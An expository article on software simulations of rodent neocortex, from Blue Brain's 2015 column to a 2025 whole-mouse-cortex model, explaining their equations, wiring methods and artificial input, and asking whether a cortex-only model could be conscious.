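# Detailed simulations of the neocortex, and whether a cortex alone could be conscious

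## Cortex, columns and the question the simulations raise

The neocortex is the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a millimetre or two thick in a mouse or rat and somewhat thicker in a human. Perception and planning depend on it, as does language in people. Since 2005 several research groups have rebuilt pieces of rodent neocortex in software, neuron by neuron, and in 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of a mouse's whole cortex. These are all cortex-only simulations, in which the cortical tissue interacts as a circuit and everything else, from the brainstem to the body, is either absent or replaced by artificial signals from the modellers.

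Many neuroscientists think that conscious experience depends more closely on the cortex than on any other part of the brain. If they are right, a good enough model of cortex might seem to contain whatever consciousness requires. Others hold that a cortex alone would experience nothing, however accurate the model. The simulations make this a question about particular systems, whose parts and activity their builders have described in great detail.

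### Layers, inputs and the column

Anatomists number the layers of the neocortex, or cortex for short, from the surface inwards. Layer 1 holds few cell bodies and consists mostly of fibres and branch tips. Most neurons in the other layers belong to two broad families. Pyramidal cells excite the neurons they contact, and many send their output over long distances. A typical one also has a tall dendrite (an input-collecting branch) that climbs towards the surface, so a pyramidal cell in layer 5 can pick up signals arriving in layer 1. Interneurons connect locally and mostly inhibit their neighbours. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project, the longest-running of the simulation efforts. In the paper that set out its plan, Markram (2006) put pyramidal cells at 75 to 80% of cortical neurons and counted more than 30 types of interneuron.

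Cortical cells get most of their input from other cortical cells. Detailed information from the eyes, ears and skin reaches the cortex through the thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures near the centre of the brain, and arrives mainly in layer 4 of the sensory areas. Layers 5 and 6 send signals back to the thalamus.

The brainstem, the stalk between brain and spinal cord, sends the cortex a different kind of signal. Some of its cells release neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and serotonin across wide stretches of cortex. These chemicals carry little detail about the world, but they change how neurons respond to other signals. Acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, reaches the cortex largely from the basal forebrain, a cluster of cells at the base of the front of the brain. The release of all three changes between waking and sleep. Damage to a small area of the upper brainstem can leave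 a person in a coma even when the cortex is uninjured.

Most modellers who cannot build a whole cortex start with a column, a cylinder about half a millimetre wide that runs through all six layers. The idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, who recorded from the touch area of a cat's cortex in the 1950s and found that neurons stacked above one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulation. He took these stacks to be the basic units of the cortex. Neuroscientists have argued about this ever since. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams titled their critical 2005 review *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, and the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* has an entry for 2008 on the continuing debate over the size and location of columns.

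Markram's working definition does not depend on how that debate ends. He based the column's width on how far the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells spread, reasoning that a circuit has to reach a certain size before it can supply one of its own neurons with realistic input. A column in this sense is a convenient sample of tissue, and the definition gives no reason to think it is also a unit of mind.

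### From one column to a mouse's whole cortex

IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched Blue Brain on 1 July 2005. EPFL's president, Patrick Aebischer, wanted the university to be strong in both computing and biomedicine, and had recruited Henry Markram in 2002. "Henry gave us an excuse to buy a Blue Gene," he said of the IBM supercomputer, according to Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*.

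The team chose the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, of a two-week-old rat for practical reasons. Brain slices survive well at that age, their neurons are easy to see, and Markram's laboratory had already spent a decade recording from this tissue. About four years into the project, in the Discover interview *The Man Who Builds Brains*, Markram said he had not started lower in the brain because the cortex is more ordered and therefore easier to model, whereas neurons in the brainstem come in all kinds of shapes and have "no distinguishing features". He did not argue in that interview that a mind could do without a brainstem.

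The date of the first column depends on what one counts. Markram's paper of February 2006 mentions a version with 10,000 neurons, already built and running but not yet calibrated. The project's timeline dates the first model, which had simplified neurons, to the summer of 2006, and the completion of an initial rat column to November 2007. The full account, a paper in *Cell* with 82 contributing scientists, appeared in October 2015. The project presented the column it described as a first draft.

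By then Markram had moved on to the Human Brain Project, which he had conceived with the aim of simulating a human brain. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of its two flagship research programmes. A restructuring in 2016 spread the money meant for simulation across neuroscience more widely. Blue Brain continued to model rodent brains. In 2023 it released a model of a much larger part of the young rat's somatosensory cortex, with over 4 million neurons, and a separate model of a small circuit in the mouse thalamus.

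The forecasts had gone far beyond this. In 2006 Markram expected a cellular model of an entire brain to take about a decade. In 2008 he estimated that a complete rat brain would take two years. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) announced that the project would end that December. It left detailed models of single regions, along with methods, data and software for building more. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit foundation, has continued work on the models and the platform since 2025.

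Two other groups worked in parallel with Blue Brain. One, the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, modelled the visual cortex of the mouse. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), its work differed from Blue Brain's mainly in how closely it tied its model to data from the same circuit it was modelling. The Allen Institute still used Blue Brain's tools to make 40 neuron models, which it released in 2016.

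The Jülich research centre in Germany built a simpler model. It has the full number of neurons and synapses (the contacts between neurons) under about a square millimetre of cortical surface, but each neuron is a single point without branches. Markram had objected in 2006 that such models' lack of realism "severely limits their biological interpretation". Their simplicity also makes them easy to share and to run on new hardware. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how the Jülich circuit became a common test for brain-inspired chips.

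Detailed simulations reached a whole cortex in November 2025, when the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex whose neurons have branches and ion channels. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* rightly called it a technical milestone. GeekWire reported the caution that the run showed technical feasibility, and that biological realism would take much more data and model building.

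Later simulations have included more neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to simulate 86 billion spiking neurons, as many as a human brain has. They derived the wiring from brain scans, which show bundles of fibres rather than individual cells. The number of neurons in a model is therefore a poor measure of how closely it resembles a brain.

### What Markram claimed, and what his critics answered

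Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks. It differs from intelligence, and also from self-consciousness, since an animal might feel pain without thinking about itself. Statements about Blue Brain have often conflated the three.

Markram's 2006 paper discusses tracing how biological intelligence emerges, but it mentions consciousness only in its closing sentence, where he hoped the project would help to "generate new theories" of it. He was much bolder with the journalist Jonah Lehrer, whose *Out of the Blue* (2008) reports Markram saying that a brain built right "will do everything". When Lehrer asked whether that included self-consciousness, Markram answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything." His reason was that consciousness is "just a massive amount of information being exchanged" by brain cells, so a precise enough model of the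 exchange should produce a conscious mind.

The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but theories of consciousness disagree about the premise. Some identify consciousness with a way of handling information. Others identify it with a physical structure or trace it to the regulation of a living body. On those views, a model could reproduce every exchange of signals without being conscious.

Markram was talking about a whole brain. He planned to put a simulated rat brain into a robot rat, because he thought that only a model able to move about would show what it could do. In the *Discover* interview he said that gamma oscillations, fast rhythms that one well-known theory treats as the basis of consciousness, had appeared in the column without anyone building them in. He immediately added that he did not think Blue Brain was conscious at that point. He compared consciousness to a change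 of phase, as when a liquid becomes a gas, and said that the project might find out how much detail the change requires.

In that comparison, only the amount of detail varies, but a model can also be perfectly detailed and lack a part. Markram did allow that a scaled-up model might turn out not to be conscious. He told Lehrer that this result might be even more interesting, because people would then have to ask, "What are we missing?"

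His critics at the time mostly questioned whether the model could be built or was worth funding. The computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had declared the project "bound to fail" because he thought the mind was still too mysterious to model. Others called it a waste of money that would be better spent on molecular biologists. Only one objection, which Lehrer connects with Thomas Nagel, bears directly on consciousness. It holds that a complete physical description of the neurons would still not explain why their activity feels like anything. If it is correct, it applies to living brains as much as to simulated ones, so it gives no special reason to doubt the simulation. But it does mean that nobody could tell whether the model was conscious by inspecting its activity. None of the critics Lehrer reports asked what a cortex would lack without a brainstem.

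The Blue Brain Project's later *FAQ* says that simulating consciousness was never a goal, and blames the media for dwelling on it. It adds that nobody knows what consciousness requires, so a simulation would be decades or centuries away if every atomic interaction matters, but something that looks like consciousness might appear sooner if the basic interactions between neurons are enough. Even then, it says, "simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself". The FAQ gives no argument for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with what Markram told Lehrer.

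### Candidate subjects and the four test systems

No instrument detects experience, so the best available method is to assume each theory of consciousness in turn and work out what it implies about a given model. The result is only as reliable as the theory. A system *counts* if it meets conditions that are sufficient for experience under the theory, and is *ruled out* if it lacks something necessary. Otherwise its status is *undetermined*, either because the theory is too vague to settle the question or because nobody has made the measurement that would settle it. A system that is not ruled out is a *candidate subject* for that theory. This includes undetermined systems, so the label by itself does not mean that experience is likely.

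Four systems serve as test cases.

| Test system | What it contains | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | One block of a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, about 31,000 neurons | Blue Brain Project |
| The somatosensory model | The young rat's somatosensory cortex apart from the whisker area, over 4 million neurons | Blue Brain Project and collaborators |
| The 2025 mouse cortex | A whole mouse cortex in 86 regions, about 9 million neurons | Allen Institute, University of Electro-Communications and partners |
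| The ideal cortical simulation | A whole cortex, every cell and connection exactly right | Nobody; it is a thought experiment |

The simulations also differ in which parts of the cortex they include. The column is a fragment of a single area. The somatosensory model is far larger but still serves one sense, so it has no visual or frontal areas. The mouse cortex has them, which matters to any theory that requires communication across the whole cortex. The ideal simulation has no missing data or wrong parameters, so a theory that still rules out consciousness in it must do so on grounds other than inaccuracy. It has no thalamus, brainstem or body, and any input it receives is artificial and does not depend on what the cortex does.

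The theories seldom conflict in this way over ordinary animals. A waking rat has a brainstem that sustains wakefulness, a body to maintain, and an active cortex that exchanges signals with its thalamus. One theory may attribute consciousness to the cortical activity and another to the brainstem, but both imply that the rat is conscious when awake and probably not under deep anaesthesia, because the drug disturbs all of these at once.

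When brainstem damage puts a patient in a coma, the activity of the cortex changes too. Such injuries therefore do not clearly show whether the brainstem is an enabling condition, which keeps the conscious process running and which a substitute might replace, or a constitutive condition, which is part of the process itself. In a simulation, the modeller can supply the cortex with artificial input and, in the ideal case, keep its activity exactly as it would be in a waking animal, without a brainstem. That cortex might still be conscious if the brainstem is only an enabling condition, but not if it is a constitutive one.

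A simulation also separates the pattern of firing from the physical events that produce it. In animals, both always occur in the same cells. In a simulation, the pattern is that of a cortex, but the events that produce it take place in processors and memory chips. This difference need not matter under theories that define consciousness by what a system does, but a theory that defines it by physical cause and effect has to be applied to the chips.

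## How a piece of cortex is rebuilt in software

In the 2015 column, the processors repeatedly calculate the voltage in roughly eight million short pieces of nerve cell, using time steps of a fraction of a millisecond. The rest of the model determines which pieces exist, which ion channels they contain and which of them affect one another. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) measured only a small part of these details directly and used rules to fill in the rest, so the column depends on their rules as much as on their recordings.

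### Recording, tracing and sorting the cells

The team cut living slices, 0.3 millimetres thick, from the hind-limb area of the touch cortex in two-week-old rats. They attached a glass electrode to each of more than 14,000 neurons, recorded its response to injected current and filled it with a stain that makes its branches visible. Only 2,052 stained well enough for an expert to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of those into three-dimensional computer models.

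Experts sorted the cells into 55 shape types, separating inhibitory cells mostly by their axons (output fibres) and excitatory cells by their dendrites. The boundaries between types depend partly on judgement. For the 43 types with enough examples, an automatic classifier agreed with the experts about 70% of the time when it used only the most informative features. It still scored about 40% when the team shuffled the labels.

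Slicing the tissue cuts off some branches, so the team had to repair the traced cells. Software regrew severed dendrites using the branching statistics of the same cell's intact dendrites, and repaired severed axons with whole branches copied from other cells of the same type. The team then made more cells by copying these and randomly varying the lengths and angles of their branches. Many neurons in the column are therefore composites that statistically resemble real cells but don't exactly match any observed cell.

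The team also applied a standard set of current pulses to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted them by how they fired. Some fired steadily, some stuttered and some started late. The team found ten firing types for inhibitory cells but only one for excitatory cells, because excitatory cells this young showed no significant bursting, although many layer 5 pyramidal cells burst in adult rats. Most inhibitory shapes occurred with several firing patterns, and combining shape with firing type produced 207 types of neuron.

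### The voltage equation and its unknowns

To simulate a neuron, the software divides it into compartments no more than 20 micrometres long and treats the voltage inside each one as uniform. The average cell has about 260. Each compartment obeys a version of the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out for the squid's giant axon in 1952:

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\sum_k \bar g_{k,i}\,m_k^{x_k}h_k^{y_k}(V_i-E_k) - g_{L,i}(V_i-E_L) + \sum_j\frac{V_j-V_i}{R_{ij}} - I_{\text{syn},i} + I_{\text{inj},i}$$

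The left side is the rate at which the voltage $V_i$ of compartment $i$ changes, multiplied by the capacitance $C_i$, which measures how much charge the membrane stores per volt. The terms on the right are the currents that change it:

- The first sum runs over the types of ion channel, $k$. Here $\bar g_{k,i}$ is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and $E_k$ is the voltage at which their current stops. $E_k$ is +50 millivolts (mV) for sodium and −85 mV for potassium. The gating variables $m_k$ and $h_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels have activated and how far they remain free of inactivation. The exponents $x_k$ and $y_k$ give the number of gates of each kind.
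- $g_{L,i}(V_i-E_L)$ is a leak through channels that are always open, with conductance $g_{L,i}$ and resting point $E_L$.
- The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments $j$, through the resistance $R_{ij}$ of the cell's interior.
- $I_{\text{syn},i}$ is the current through synapses on the compartment, and $I_{\text{inj},i}$ is any current that the experimenter injects.

The gates change with the voltage. Each follows an equation of the form

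$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{m_\infty(V)-m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

where $m_\infty(V)$ is the value at which the gate would settle if the voltage stayed at $V$, and $\tau_m(V)$ is the time it takes to get close. Sodium channels have fast activation gates. A small rise in voltage opens some of them, the incoming sodium raises the voltage further, and more of them open. Then the channels inactivate while slower potassium channels open and bring the voltage back down. The result is a spike, which nobody has to program separately.

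The model includes 13 kinds of ionic current. Published experiments supplied their gating behaviour, but not how densely each channel sits on each part of each type of cell, which is the value of $\bar g$. The team found these densities by evolutionary search. A typical search started with 1,024 candidate sets of densities, simulated the cell with each and compared the results with recordings. For every feature, such as spike height or firing rate, the software calculated

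$$Z=\frac{|f-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $f$ is the simulated value and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across real cells. Candidates with low scores passed mutated and recombined versions of their densities to the next generation. After 100 to 200 generations, the team kept the best.

Markram and colleagues ran this search for only 14 electrical models and transplanted the resulting channel densities into thousands of other cell shapes. About 40% of the transplants still behaved like real cells and went into a pool of 121,231 neuron models. The search finds a mixture of channels that makes the model cell fire correctly, but the rat's cell may have a different mixture, because different mixtures can produce very similar firing. The team argues that testing each cell against separate recordings keeps this uncertainty from affecting the network's behaviour. That is reasonable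 for spikes at the cell body, where they made most of the recordings, but they had less data on the dendrites. In the model, a signal travelling down the tall dendrite of a pyramidal cell shrinks to about a third of its size every 174 micrometres. An earlier study measured 273 micrometres in adult rats, and the team attributes the difference to the thicker dendrites of adults.

The software models the axon much more simply. It simulates only the first 60 micrometres, where spikes start, and replaces the rest with a delay. When a spike forms, the software sends a message to each of the axon's synapses, delayed as if the signal travelled at 300 micrometres per millisecond.

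### Placing the cells and deriving the wiring

The block is as tall as the cortex, about 2.1 millimetres. To choose its width, the team added cells in a widening circle until the density of dendrites at the centre almost stopped rising, which happened at a radius of 210 micrometres. They turned the circle into a hexagon of the same area so that blocks would fit together. Published estimates of neuron density ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, which was too low to account for the known number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000. Multiplying density by volume gave around 31,000 neurons, 87% of them excitatory. For each position, an algorithm picked a cell whose branches would end in the right layers.

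No one had a wiring diagram for this tissue, so the team derived one from the shapes of the neurons. Software found every place where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse, about 638 million in all, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. The team then removed all but about one in 17 of these contacts in three stages. They first deleted contacts at random. Then they deleted connections that had very few contacts, because a connection between two cortical cells usually has several. Finally they deleted more connections at random until the spacing of boutons, the swellings on an axon that form synapses, matched measurements.

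The finished column occupies 0.29 cubic millimetres. Its 31,000 neurons form about 8 million connections, with 37 million synapses in total. The team built 42 versions, none of which is a copy of a particular piece of brain. Each version used measurements from one of five rats, or the average of all five, and a different random draw.

The team pruned the wiring to match the density of synapses on each axon, so that density doesn't test the method. The test is whether the method correctly predicts which kinds of cell connect, and how often. In the companion study that introduced the algorithm, the team compared its output with anatomical data not used in the construction and found broad agreement. But the method assumes that axons connect with whatever they pass, subject only to the general pruning rules, and electron microscopy has since shown that some inhibitory cells are more selective.

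The column also lacks most of the synapses its cells would have in a living brain. Markram and colleagues estimated from the length of bare dendrite that another 147 million synapses must come from neurons outside the block, so the model has only about a fifth of the inputs. Fibres from the thalamus, which the team added for experiments with stimuli, supply only about 1% of the total. Most of the missing synapses come from neurons elsewhere in the cortex, so a model of more cortex would supply many of them.

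### One spike, one connection

Signals pass between cortical cells when a spike causes a synapse to release a packet of transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell. Release is a matter of chance, and a synapse that has just released needs time to recover. The column uses a description of this process by Misha Tsodyks and Markram from the 1990s. For the $n$th spike in a series, it keeps track of $u_n$, the fraction of the available transmitter that the spike uses, and $R_n$, the fraction available when the spike arrives. The average response is proportional to $u_nR_n$, and the two quantities change from one spike to the next as follows:

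$$u_{n+1}=U+u_n(1-U)\,e^{-\Delta t/F}$$

$$R_{n+1}=1-\big[1-R_n(1-u_n)\big]\,e^{-\Delta t/D}$$

$U$ is the fraction that a rested synapse uses, $\Delta t$ is the time between the spikes, $D$ is the time constant of recovery and $F$ is the time constant with which any temporary boost to release fades. A rested synapse starts with $u_1=U$ and $R_1=1$. In the simulation, each synapse is a single release site that is either ready or empty. A ready site releases with probability $u$, and a failed release uses nothing up. The average over many trials matches the equations.

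Connections between pyramidal cells have average values of $U=0.5$, $D=671$ milliseconds and $F=17$ milliseconds. Suppose one pyramidal cell contacts another at four synapses, each 300 micrometres along the first cell's axon. When the first cell fires, the signal reaches the synapses one millisecond later. Each synapse has a 50% chance of releasing transmitter, so two release it on average, and the probability that at least one does is 94%.

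At each successful synapse, a conductance opens and closes according to

$$g(t)=\hat g\,B\left(e^{-t/\tau_d}-e^{-t/\tau_r}\right)$$

where $\hat g$ is the peak conductance, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_d$ are the rise and decay times, and $B$ is a constant that makes the peak equal to $\hat g$. For the fast channels, called AMPA receptors, the rise time is 0.2 milliseconds and the decay time 1.74 milliseconds. The average peak for an excitatory synapse is 0.85 nanosiemens, and it arrives half a millisecond after release. These channels drive the voltage towards 0 mV. If the receiving dendrite is at −70 mV, about 60 picoamperes flow in at each active synapse. A second kind of channel, the NMDA receptor, stays open much longer, with a decay time of 43 milliseconds, but magnesium ions block most of its current unless the dendrite is already depolarised. By the time the signal reaches the cell body, it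 amounts to something like a millivolt. The cell needs many such signals close together to fire.

When a second spike arrives 50 milliseconds later, the synapses are partly depleted. The equations give $u_2=0.51$ and $R_2=0.54$, so the average response is 55% of the first.

These values come from slices bathed in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre (mM). The fluid around cells in a living brain has about half as much, and synapses release less when calcium is low. The team therefore rescaled $U$ along a curve of the form

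$$\frac{U(c)}{U(2)}=\frac{c^4/(c^4+K^4)}{2^4/(2^4+K^4)}$$

where $c$ is the calcium concentration in mM and $K$ sets how sensitive the synapse is. For synapses between pyramidal cells, $K$ is 2.79 mM. In some simulations meant to resemble the living brain, Markram and colleagues used 1.25 mM, which lowers $U$ from 0.5 to 0.09. The same four contacts now have only about a one-in-three chance of transmitting anything. They also hardly tire, and the second response averages 96% of the first. Synapses between pyramidal cells and the inhibitory cells that target cell bodies have a $K$ of 1.09 mM and keep more than two-thirds of their strength. A small change in calcium therefore shifts the whole circuit towards inhibition.

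The equations are better established than the numbers that go into them. The column has 1,941 kinds of connection between shape types, and experimenters had measured synaptic conductance for very few of them. For nine of those few, the simulated responses were too small, so the team concluded that published conductances for excitatory connections were about three times too low. It then raised these conductances until the responses fitted, and gave most other connections an average for their broad class. In a test on ten kinds of connection not used in these averages, simulated and measured responses correlated at 0.6. The averages are therefore informative, but the value for a given connection may be far from correct.

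### What the column leaves out

Markram and colleagues list what their model omits. The column has no glia, the non-neuronal cells that clear away neurotransmitter and regulate the fluid around neurons, and no blood vessels. It has no gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts found mainly between inhibitory cells. Its synapses weaken with use and recover within seconds but never change permanently, so the column cannot learn or form a lasting memory. It also has no neuromodulators. The experimenters can inject a steady current to imitate one effect of these chemicals, a general rise in excitability, but nothing in the model releases or responds to them.

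Later work has filled some of these gaps. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit*, published in 2025, combines about 28,000 Blue Brain neurons with blood vessels and astrocytes, a common type of glia, to study how ageing affects the brain's energy supply. But such additions exist in separate versions built for different questions, and no published model combines them all.

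### The larger somatosensory model

The Blue Brain Project later built a model about 140 times larger than the column, following the same general plan. It has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, and covers eight subregions of the young rat's touch cortex. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its cells and wiring in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its electrical behaviour in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*.

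The new model takes its geometry from a brain atlas, so the cortex curves and varies in thickness as it does in the animal. It also adds connections between different parts of the region. Wiring derived from overlap misses these because axons traced in slices lose the long branches that run to neighbouring areas. Reimann and colleagues still used overlap for 9.1 billion local synapses, but based the other 4.1 billion on maps of long-range connections in the mouse, stretched to fit the rat. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the model still lacks about two synapses for every one it contains.

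The cells and synapses are improved versions of the old ones. A synapse can now release several packets of transmitter at once, which brings the variability of responses closer to recordings. The fitted channel densities also transfer to new cell shapes about five times as well as before. Once the team had set a property using data about single cells or synapses, they did not change it to make the network behave better. That left only ten free parameters at the network level, all describing the artificial noise that replaces missing input. This restriction is a good safeguard, because a model with millions of adjustable synapses could be made to reproduce almost any recording.

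Isbister and colleagues also built a second wiring diagram to test the assumption that axons connect with whatever they pass. It draws on MICrONS, an electron-microscope reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. There, one group of inhibitory cells concentrates its synapses on cell bodies and nearby dendrites, and another mainly contacts other inhibitory cells. Reimann and colleagues showed that overlap followed by general pruning could not produce these preferences. For the new wiring, they started again from all the possible contacts, deleted contacts with a higher probability if they were on the wrong kind of target, and then pruned to the measured density. The result follows the statistics of the mouse tissue rather than copying its actual connections.

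The rewired circuit needed more artificial input to reach lifelike firing rates, because its inhibitory cells inhibit one another more strongly. The team kept the original wiring as the default. The mouse data show a different number of synapses per connection than light microscopy had found in rats, and the difference could be due to the species, the brain area or the method. They also released the rewired version for a smaller part of the model, so that others can compare the two.

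Reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the results solid but noted that a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them. That criticism applies more to the experiments than to the model, since studying connections between subregions requires modeling more than one. This model also lacks glia and gap junctions, and much of its data comes from mice, adult animals or other parts of the cortex.

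### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues built the mouse simulation and presented it at a supercomputing conference (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It has roughly 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is very fast for a network of branching cells this large, and it makes experiments lasting several simulated minutes practical.

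The speed comes partly from Neulite, a new simulator the team wrote. It leaves out many features of a general-purpose program and uses Fugaku's ability to apply one instruction to many numbers at once. A companion program builds the network with an extended version of the Allen Institute's modelling tools.

It also comes from simpler cells. The team used the Allen Institute's "perisomatic" models, which have realistic branches but active ion channels only at and around the cell body. In the dendrites, the voltage equation loses its first sum and keeps only the leak, the synapses and the current between compartments. These dendrites weaken signals as they pass them along, and they cannot produce spikes of their own. The dendrites of real pyramidal cells in layer 5 can, and the two Blue Brain models at least include the channels involved. The mouse model covers far more of the cortex than those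 two, with less detail in each cell.

It also has fewer synapses than expected, averaging about 2,900 per neuron. Markram and colleagues estimated nearly 6,000 per neuron for their piece of rat cortex, including inputs from outside it. The comparison is rough because the species and ages differ, but a model that includes every cortical area should have most of those outside inputs.

The model has no thalamus or brainstem, so its neurons must be excited either by the cells themselves or by input that the modellers supply. Neulite's summary of the work covers the network's size, the cell model and the code optimisation, but does not describe that input or compare the resulting activity with recordings from mice. The Allen Institute suggests using the model to study how seizures spread and how brain waves shape focus, both of which would require realistic activity.

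### How the models compare

Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute made different compromises in their 2020 model of the mouse's primary visual cortex. They modeled branches only for the cells in the core and surrounded them with point neurons, which take little computation to simulate and keep the edge of the circuit from falling silent. Isbister and colleagues point out that Billeh's team delivered outside input through synapses on the dendrites, which is anatomically more realistic than injecting it at the cell body. But the team also adjusted the strength of synapses within the circuit until the firing rates matched recordings, so the match is weaker evidence that the individual parts are right.

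In 2023, Salvador Dura-Bernal and colleagues modelled a narrow cylinder of mouse motor cortex. Their model is smaller than the 2015 column, but it receives simulated input from seven other regions, including parts of the thalamus. They also imitated the effect of noradrenaline by changing one type of ion channel, so the model represents a neuromodulator at least indirectly.

The Jülich circuit consists entirely of point neurons. Each has one voltage, which rises and falls with the neuron's input and resets after a spike. A single equation for this voltage replaces the hundreds that a detailed cell needs.

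| Model | Tissue | Size | How it represents a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | Young rat, touch cortex | 31,000 neurons, 37 million synapses | Branches with active channels |
| The somatosensory model | Young rat, eight subregions of touch cortex | 4.2 million neurons, 13.2 billion synapses | Branches with active channels |
| The 2025 mouse cortex | Mouse, whole cortex | About 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Branches, active channels only near the cell body |
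| Billeh and colleagues (2020) | Mouse, primary visual cortex | About 230,000 neurons, of which about 52,000 have branches | Branches with active channels only near the cell body, surrounded by point neurons |
| Dura-Bernal and colleagues (2023) | Mouse, primary motor cortex | Over 10,000 neurons, 30 million synapses | Branches, greatly simplified in many cell types |
| Jülich microcircuit | Generic early sensory cortex, one square millimetre | About 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | Point neurons |

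Point-neuron models are the first to approach human scale because they need less computing power. Researchers at Jülich plan to use the JUPITER supercomputer to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, which has around 16 billion neurons. In 2026 Feng and colleagues passed that number by simulating 86 billion spiking neurons. Neither project has human data equivalent to the rat recordings used to build the 2015 column. Even with a faster computer, a detailed human model would need measurements of cells, synapses and wiring that nobody has yet made for the whole cortex.

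## What stands in for the missing rest of the brain

When Isbister and colleagues first ran their somatosensory model, none of its neurons fired, because cells in a silent network don't receive the signals that would make them fire. The team had to add excitation from outside to produce any activity. The activity in these simulations, including any feature that might be relevant to a theory of consciousness, therefore depends partly on input that the modellers made up.

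### How much input is missing

Isbister and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one column of the model and the six around it, which together have about 210,000 neurons. Using data on connections in the mouse brain, they estimated that these seven columns lack about seven synapses for every one they contain, compared with two in the full model. This means that about seven-eighths of a neuron's input is missing in the seven columns, and about two-thirds in the full model.

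These figures are rough. Markram and colleagues estimated that their single column was missing four-fifths of its input. A single column should be missing a larger share than seven columns, because it contains fewer of each cell's partners, so at least one of the estimates must be fairly inaccurate. Both estimates place most of the input outside the model.

### A fluctuating conductance at each cell body

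A living cortical cell receives thousands of small, irregular signals from outside its neighbourhood. Their sum resembles a conductance that wanders around an average value, so Isbister and colleagues injected a conductance of this kind at each cell body. They generated it with an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which describes a quantity that random kicks push about while a steady pull brings it back towards its mean:

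$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-\frac{g-g_0}{\tau}+\sqrt{D}\,\chi(t),\qquad D=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}$$

Here $g$ is the conductance and $g_0$ is its mean. The first term pulls $g$ back towards the mean, more strongly the further away it is. The second term adds random fluctuations, whose size is set by $D$. In this term, $\chi(t)$ is white noise, so its values at different times are unrelated. The resulting conductance has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The correlation time $\tau$ determines how quickly the conductance changes. The correlation between values separated by a time $s$ is $e^{-s/\tau}$, which falls to 37% after one correlation time.

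A large cell needs more conductance than a small one to produce the same change in voltage. The team therefore set the mean as a percentage $p$ of each cell's input conductance $G_{\text{in}}$, which is the inverse of its electrical resistance at rest, and set the spread as a fixed ratio $R$ of the mean:

$$g_0=\frac{p}{100}\,G_{\text{in}},\qquad \sigma=R\,g_0$$

Suppose a cell has a resistance of 100 megaohms, so $G_{\text{in}}$ is 10 nanosiemens. With $p=20$ and $R=0.4$, the injected conductance averages 2 nanosiemens with a standard deviation of 0.8. About 1,000 releases a second from average excitatory synapses would produce the same mean, counting only the fast AMPA channels.

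The injected conductance is purely excitatory because the team judged that the model's own inhibitory cells provide enough inhibition. Each neuron's injected conductance also varies independently of the others'.

### Finding the right amount of noise

When the team gave all neurons the same noise settings, some populations became highly active while others stayed silent, or the whole network burst in synchrony. They therefore grouped the neurons by layer and by whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This gave nine populations, because layers 2 and 3 count as one and layer 1 has only inhibitory cells. Each population has its own mean input and all nine share the ratio $R$, so the model has ten free parameters.

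The calibration adjusts the nine means until each population fires at a chosen fraction of the rate recorded in animals. The team used fractions because electrodes placed outside cells tend to pick up the most active ones and miss the silent ones, which makes the recorded averages too high by an unknown amount. The team tried ten fractions from 0.1 to 1 and assumed that the bias is the same for all populations.

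The paper's supplementary figures illustrate the procedure with the excitatory cells of layer 5. With invented round numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose these cells fire at 2 spikes per second in recordings and the chosen fraction is 0.3. The target is then 0.6 spikes per second.
2. The team switches off all connections between neurons and runs one-second simulations with many combinations of mean and spread. These show how fast the isolated cells fire for any given input. Say that a mean of 20% produces 0.6 spikes per second.
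3. The first guess is that connecting the neurons makes no difference, so the team reconnects them and uses 20%. But layer 5 cells excite one another, and the population now fires at 1 spike per second.
4. Ten such simulations, one for each target fraction, give ten pairs of unconnected rate $U$ and connected rate $C$. The team fits them with a curve, $C=\alpha e^{\beta U}+\kappa$. If $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1.83$ and $\kappa=-0.5$, then a connected rate of 0.6 requires an unconnected rate of $\ln(2.2)/1.83$, or 0.43.
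5. The team looks up the mean input that makes isolated cells fire at 0.43 spikes per second and runs the connected network again. The inputs to the other eight populations have changed too, so the result is still slightly wrong, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

The calibration reached its targets after five rounds of ten simulations, each covering 6.5 seconds of activity. Later calibrations for other calcium levels and values of $R$ started from this solution and took three rounds.

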